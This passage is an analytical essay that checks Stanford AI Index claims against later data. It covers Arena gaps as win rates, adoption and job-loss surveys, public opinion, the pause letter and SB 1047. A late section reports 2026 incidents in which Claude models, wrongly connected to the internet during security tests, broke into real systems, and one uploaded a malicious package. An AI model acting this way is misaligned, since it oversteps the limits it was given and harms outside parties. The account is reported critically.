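The percentage means very little because Arena scores work like chess ratings, where the starting point is arbitrary and only the difference between two players matters. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap from 1.70% to 0.97%, and subtracting 1,000 would widen it to 6.4%, though the models would be the same. Gradient Flow's version, in which the open-weight gap narrowed from about "8 percentage points" to 2%, has the same problem.

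A better measure is how often people would prefer the leading model. For a difference of *d* points, the expected win rate, counting a tie as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Google's model scored 1,385 and DeepSeek's scored 1,362, so *d* is 23, and someone comparing their answers would choose Google's about 53% of the time.

The 2025 edition doesn't print the scores behind the January 2024 gaps, so converting them to win rates means assuming a score for the leading model. If it had about 1,250 points, a lead of 9.26% was about 106 points, which gives a win rate of 65%. Any plausible score gives between 64% and 66%. So the American lead shrank a lot in thirteen months, but the top American model had started out winning about two comparisons in three and ended up winning slightly more than half.

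The table applies the same formula to the figures in both editions.

| Comparison | Date | Edition | Lead in points | Lead as published | Leader's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US over China | January 2024 | 2025 | about 106 (estimated) | 9.26% | 65% |
| Closed over open-weight | January 2024 | 2025 | about 93 (estimated) | 8.04% | 63% |
| Both | February 2025 | 2025 | 23 | 1.70% | 53% |
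| Closed over open-weight | August 2024 | 2026 | 7 | 0.5% | 51% |
| US over China | February 2025 | 2026 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| US over China | March 2026 | 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Closed over open-weight | March 2026 | 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 57% |

China also narrowed the gap on other tests during 2024. The American lead fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, from 24.3 to 1.6 on the MATH competition problems, and from 31.6 to 3.7 on the coding test HumanEval. These percentages have a true zero, but differences between two strong models can be hidden when both score near the maximum. On MMMU, which was harder for the models of the time, the United States still led by 8.1 points.

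### Quantity and quality of research

Maslej told Lorica that China produced the most AI publications and patents, but that the United States was far ahead among the most-cited papers. He concluded that American research was still of higher quality on average, though the gap was closing.

The top-100 list can't show this because it covers only the most successful papers, but other figures in the 2025 edition support him. In 2023 China produced 23.2% of AI publications and received 22.6% of citations, while the United States produced 9.2% and received 13.0%. The average American paper therefore had about 45% more citations than the average Chinese one. Citations are an imperfect sign of quality, and a paper with authors in both countries counts for both.

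The American lead in the most-cited papers has since become small. The United States contributed to 64 of the 100 most-cited papers from 2021 and China to 33. For 2023 the numbers were 50 and 34, and for 2024 they were 46 and 41. Maslej's description of the United States as "far ahead" was fair when he gave it, but it no longer is. Patents still fit his account better. China received 74% of the AI patents granted in 2024, but American patents received more than half of all citations to AI patents granted since 2010.

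Maslej also gave counts of notable models from a list that Epoch AI maintains. In 2024, 40 came from the United States, 15 from China and three from Europe. The 2025 counts were 50 for the United States and 30 for China. Although these counts are higher for 2025, the 2026 edition reports that both countries released fewer notable models that year than in 2024. Epoch AI adds older models to its list as it finds them, so the 2024 figures have gone up since Maslej quoted them. It is therefore safer to compare countries within one edition than across two.

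### Whether the gaps stayed closed

In spring 2025, according to Gradient Flow, Maslej said that open-weight models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen had "effectively closed that gap" with the best closed models. This was a reasonable summary of the Arena at the time, but Stanford HAI reports in the 2026 edition that the gap was smallest in August 2024 and then reopened as companies released new closed models. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5, by 49 points.

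The same edition says that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". Yet the American lead was 39 points in March 2026, up from five in February 2025. (The 2026 edition uses a version of the leaderboard that adjusts for the style of the answers, which may be why its February 2025 figure is lower than the 23 points in the table's earlier entry.) Calling a 49-point gap reopened and a 39-point gap closed is odd, because they correspond to win rates of 57% and 56%. Both gaps were small in March 2026, but larger than at their narrowest.

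Maslej had also said that the contest could change dramatically if Meta or another American company soon released a competitive open-weight model, but none did. On Policy Prompt, he had described Mark Zuckerberg as almost willing to "go scorched earth" by giving good models away and perhaps driving rivals out of business. But Meta's Arena score hardly moved after early 2025. By March 2026 it was 1,335, compared with 1,449 for Alibaba and 1,503 for Anthropic.

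His broader point that the top models perform similarly has held up better. In March 2026 the top models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another, so the leading model would be expected to beat the fourth-placed company's only about 53% of the time. All four companies are American, and their top models were closed. The strongest public models in late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are also American and closed. Chinese and open-weight developers had come close enough to compete but had not taken a lasting lead.

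## Business adoption, public fear and regulation

Near the end of the Policy Prompt interview, Maslej said that "technology is really a human problem more than a technical one". He explained that five or ten years earlier, researchers had mostly wanted to know whether AI could classify an image or understand speech. By 2025, several companies offered good models at falling prices, and he was more interested in whether businesses would use them and whether that would raise productivity.

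Maslej still expected the models to improve, but he thought they were already good enough that the main limit was people's ability to use them. That is only partly right, because no model that Epoch AI tested on its staff's work in 2026 met Epoch's standard for employees. A company that gets little from AI may be using it badly or asking for something the models can't yet do.

### The electricity comparison

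Maslej expected the benefits of AI to take time, as they had with electricity. He told Policy Prompt that owners of factories built around steam power had to redesign production before electricity helped them much. He said productivity usually rises broadly 10, 15 or 20 years after a new technology arrives.

The economic historian Paul David described the steps in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power to each machine. The machines had to stand where the shaft could reach them. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shaft, which saved them fairly little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the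 rest.

Electricity took longer to raise productivity than Maslej's range suggests. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but productivity in American factories didn't surge until the 1920s, about forty years later. AI may well spread faster, since a company can rent a model over the internet without putting up a new building. Still, the history of electricity is a poor reason to expect a surge from AI within 20 years.

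Maslej said that AI needed "better wiring", meaning custom applications and other ways of connecting a model to a company's work. He used chatbots for copy-editing and generating ideas, but thought a model could probably do much more of his work with the right app.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It reports the latest round of the survey behind the Index's figures on business use. Eighty percent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% credited it with any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Six percent of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of profit and described its value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of this group said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents.

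This fits Maslej's claim, but it doesn't show that redesign caused the profits. The successful organisations also spent more on AI and had more committed leaders, and the respondents estimated the effect on profit themselves.

The national figures are harder to interpret. Stanford HAI reports in the 2026 edition that American productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who sits on the Index's steering committee, suggested that this may be the early part of a "J-curve", in which companies first pay to reorganise and see the gains later. But the same chapter cites a survey of 6,000 executives in four countries, which found that most companies used AI but few had seen much improvement in productivity. Both results are compatible with a J-curve, so the idea will be hard to test for some years.

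### Advice to businesses

Maslej told Lorica that businesses should start with a small, specific use where AI has a clear benefit. This advice conflicts slightly with the electricity comparison, because factory owners gained most when they rearranged everything. A company can reconcile the two by picking one complete process, such as handling refunds, and redesigning all of it, instead of just giving every employee a chatbot.

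He also advised companies to weigh accuracy, speed and cost for each task. A law firm needs correct citations and should be willing to pay for a slower, more careful model. A shop's customer chatbot answers far more questions, so a cheap model that is fairly accurate may be better.

A simple calculation shows how this works. The expected cost of a query is

*p* + *e* × *L*,

where *p* is the price of the query, *e* is the chance of an error and *L* is the loss that an error causes. Suppose a careful model costs 5 cents per query and makes errors 1% of the time, while a cheap one costs 0.1 cents and makes errors 5% of the time. The careful model costs 4.9 cents more and lowers the chance of an error by 4 percentage points, so it is worth buying when an error costs more than 0.049 / 0.04, or about $1.23. A wrong answer about pizza toppings may cost less than that, and an invented legal citation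 will cost much more. If both prices fall tenfold, the threshold drops to about 12 cents, and the careful model becomes the better choice for many more tasks.

Maslej was more certain about when companies should start. He told Policy Prompt that they could embrace AI now on their own terms or have to do so in ten years on much worse terms, and said he would argue with anybody about this. But he gave little evidence, and a company that waits will pay lower prices and can copy what worked for others. His advice makes more sense if redesigning work takes years of practice that a latecomer can't buy.

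### What the adoption surveys measure

Maslej told Lorica that 78% of organisations used AI in at least one business function. The figure came from McKinsey surveys in 2024 and was up from 55% the year before. Stanford HAI describes it more exactly as the share of the 2,854 respondents who said their organisation used AI. An organisation whose marketing team drafts advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around AI. In a separate survey that the Index cites, only 1% of senior executives called their use of generative AI "mature".

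These surveys are decent evidence that most large organisations use AI in some form, but they give little indication of how much work it does there. Maslej acknowledged part of this on Policy Prompt, saying that some of the rise was probably marketing and fashion.

The share of organisations that reported using AI rose to 88% in 2025 and was still nearly nine in ten in 2026. Almost all organisations now give the same answer, as with a saturated benchmark, so it is more useful to ask how far their use of AI extends. In 2026, 44% of respondents told McKinsey that their organisations were scaling AI across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier.

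Estimates of how many people use AI also depend heavily on the method. The 2026 edition lists among its main findings that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years and that the United States ranks 24th in the world, with 28.3% of people using it. Both figures are for the United States. The 53% comes from a survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, and the 28.3% is Microsoft's estimate. A reader who took the 53% as a world average would conclude that Americans use AI much less than other people do, which the two figures can't show.

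### Expected and actual job losses

According to Gradient Flow, Maslej said that 43% of executives had once expected AI to shrink their workforce within three years, but only 31% did in the most recent survey. He took this as a sign that companies were using AI to help their employees rather than replace them.

The trend did not last. In later surveys, McKinsey asked about one year instead of three, and the share expecting cuts was 32% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. A company that expects to cut jobs within a year would normally expect to have fewer employees in three years too, so 32% over one year is a gloomier forecast than 31% over three.

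| Survey | Period | Share reporting or expecting a smaller workforce because of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier survey quoted by Maslej | Next three years | 43% expected it |
| Latest survey quoted by Maslej in 2025 | Next three years | 31% expected it |
| 2025 | Next year | 32% expected it |
| 2026 | Past year | 14% reported it |
| 2026 | Next year | 39% expected it |

The forecasts have also been poor. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected cuts, but a year later only 14% reported any, and two-thirds reported little or no change. The 39% who now expect cuts may be just as wrong. These figures don't measure the number of jobs lost, because a company that cuts 3% of its staff counts the same as one that cuts 30%.

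A survey about total staff numbers can also miss changes within the workforce. The 2026 edition uses American payroll data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues analysed in 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by about 16% relative to the least exposed jobs, after the researchers controlled for changes that affected a whole company. Employment of software developers in this age group had dropped nearly 20% from its 2022 peak, while the number of older developers kept growing. (The edition's list of main findings dates that fall from 2024, but the chapter itself says 2022.)

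Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated this work in August 2026, under a title that begins *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* They did not find that AI had displaced workers in general, but they found that employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

Maslej told Lorica that junior developers often took up AI tools more readily than people in mid-career, which might give them an unexpected advantage. He also cited research showing that AI improves the performance of less skilled workers by a larger proportion. Both may be true, but an employer whose junior staff get more done may decide to hire fewer of them.

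AI may not have caused the decline. The 2026 edition cites a study that found conditions in exposed occupations worsening from early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed workers and by 0.94 points among the least exposed. Those figures cover all ages, so they could easily hide a problem for people looking for their first job. The payroll studies are better evidence about young workers because they compare them with other workers at the same company.

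### Fear and optimism by country

On Policy Prompt, Maslej listed the United States, Germany, Canada and France among the countries most pessimistic about AI, and Indonesia, Mexico and Malaysia among the more enthusiastic. He said he hadn't seen good hypotheses for the difference, but guessed that people in rich countries are more pessimistic because many do office or service work that AI could threaten, while people elsewhere may feel that they have less to lose and that AI could help them "climb the ladder".

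The polling shows the same divide. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) reports that 83% of people in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand think AI products do more good than harm, compared with 40% in Canada, 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. The report's average across the surveyed countries rose only from 52% in 2022 to 55% in 2024.

Maslej's guess is plausible, but some of the data don't fit it well. Optimism rose by 10 percentage points in both Germany and France between 2022 and 2024, and the kinds of jobs people do there can't have changed much in two years. Ipsos, which ran the survey, warns that its online samples in countries such as Indonesia and Mexico are more urban and educated than the population. Those respondents are probably more likely to do office work than other people in their countries, so by Maslej's reasoning they should be more worried,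 yet they are among the most hopeful.

Trust in government is another possible explanation. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI reports that people in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic and trust their own governments the most to regulate AI. Only 31% of people in the United States trust their government to do so, the lowest share of any country surveyed. A better test of Maslej's guess would compare office workers with manual workers in the same country.

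In his April 2024 article for Stanford HAI, Maslej reported that 52% of people surveyed worldwide felt nervous about AI, up 13 percentage points from a year earlier. The 2026 AI Index found that both optimism and nervousness about AI had increased in 2025. According to Stanford HAI, 73% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public.

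### The pause letter and SB 1047

In the three long interviews, Maslej said little about catastrophic risk or about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. On Policy Prompt he mentioned that some people in the field considered superhuman AI the biggest risk, but he didn't say whether he agreed. He commented most clearly on the 2023 calls "to stop AI research" for six months. In hindsight, he said, that was "a call that perhaps came too soon", and some of the people who signed, whom he didn't name, had since admitted to being hasty. He concluded that forecasters should be humble.

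The best-known of these calls was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. It asked for less than Maslej's description suggests. The letter called on developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but other AI research could continue. It argued that companies were racing to build systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control", and that nobody should build such systems without good reason to think the risks were manageable. Developers would use the pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts could audit. If the companies refused, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium.

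Developers did not pause, and two years later their new models had caused no catastrophe. This supports Maslej if the letter was a warning about the next generation of models. But the letter did not predict a disaster within two years. It called for safety rules to be in place before anyone knew which model would be dangerous.

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023) that society should prepare for AI's largest risks well before they materialise. They warned that if society takes decades to confront these risks, as it has with climate change, it might be too late. If a harm is irreversible, waiting for proof of it means acting too late to prevent it. But people can defend almost any restriction this way by imagining a large enough harm, so someone who wants a precaution still needs a reason to think that the harm is reasonably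 likely and that the precaution would reduce it.

In a remark about California's SB 1047, Maslej said that opinions about AI are fun on social media, but that when legislators act on them, the stakes for businesses can be "very massive". He said the debate therefore has to rest more on "fact and reason". He didn't say whether the bill met that standard, or mention what the public might lose if legislators acted too late.

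California's SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill did not rest on an empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities.

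Later evidence supports part of that objection. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below 10²⁶ operations, so the bill would not have covered them. That is a good reason to choose a better threshold, but it does little to justify having no law.

The incidents of 2026 support the letter's position on control. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google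 confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

The misconfiguration was a human mistake, which fits Maslej's view that people are the main problem. But a more reliable model would have stopped when it detected signs that the targets were real, so better office procedures alone would not be enough.

These cases still fall far short of a catastrophe. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low as of July. METR was inclined to agree, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards. If METR is right, Maslej was probably correct that GPT-4's immediate successors were not dangerous enough to justify a pause, but limited capability becomes a weaker reason as the models improve.

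### Missing safety evaluations

The last two editions that Maslej edited found that standard tests of responsible AI, an important kind of evidence for regulation, were scarce. In the 2024 edition, Stanford HAI called such tests, which cover safety, fairness and factual accuracy, "seriously lacking". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly used different tests, which made their models hard to compare. The 2025 edition again described standardised evaluations as rare among the major developers, though it listed promising new ones such as HELM Safety and AIR-Bench.

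The companies tested their models for safety. But when each developer picks its own tests, a buyer or regulator can't tell whether one model is safer than another, and the developer can leave out the tests on which its model does badly.

Maslej did not mention this finding in his April 2024 article, which had sections on investment, regulation, public opinion and training costs. He didn't raise it on Policy Prompt either, even when he talked about the limits of benchmarks. He came closest in his conversation with Lorica, when he said developers had become more transparent but many still didn't fully disclose how they built and trained their models.

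His colleague Vanessa Parli was more direct about developers' claims, saying in Tech Brew's *Here are 3 big takeaways from Stanford’s AI Index report* that AI companies were "grading their own homework", with no outside organisation to check the performance they reported. That is less true now that groups such as METR and Epoch AI test leading models, but developers still decide how much access testers get.

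The problem remained in the 2026 edition, which lists Maslej as a contributor to the chapter on responsible AI. Nearly all the leading developers published capability test results, but their reporting on responsible AI benchmarks was still "spotty". The edition also cites research showing that improving a model in one respect, such as safety, can make it worse in another, such as accuracy. A developer that publishes only a good safety score may therefore be leaving out a decline in accuracy or some other measure.

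Documented AI incidents rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. More people used AI, and journalists probably paid more attention to its failures, so the count could have risen even if each use had become safer. To measure the risk per use, researchers would also need to know how often people used AI and how many failures nobody reported.
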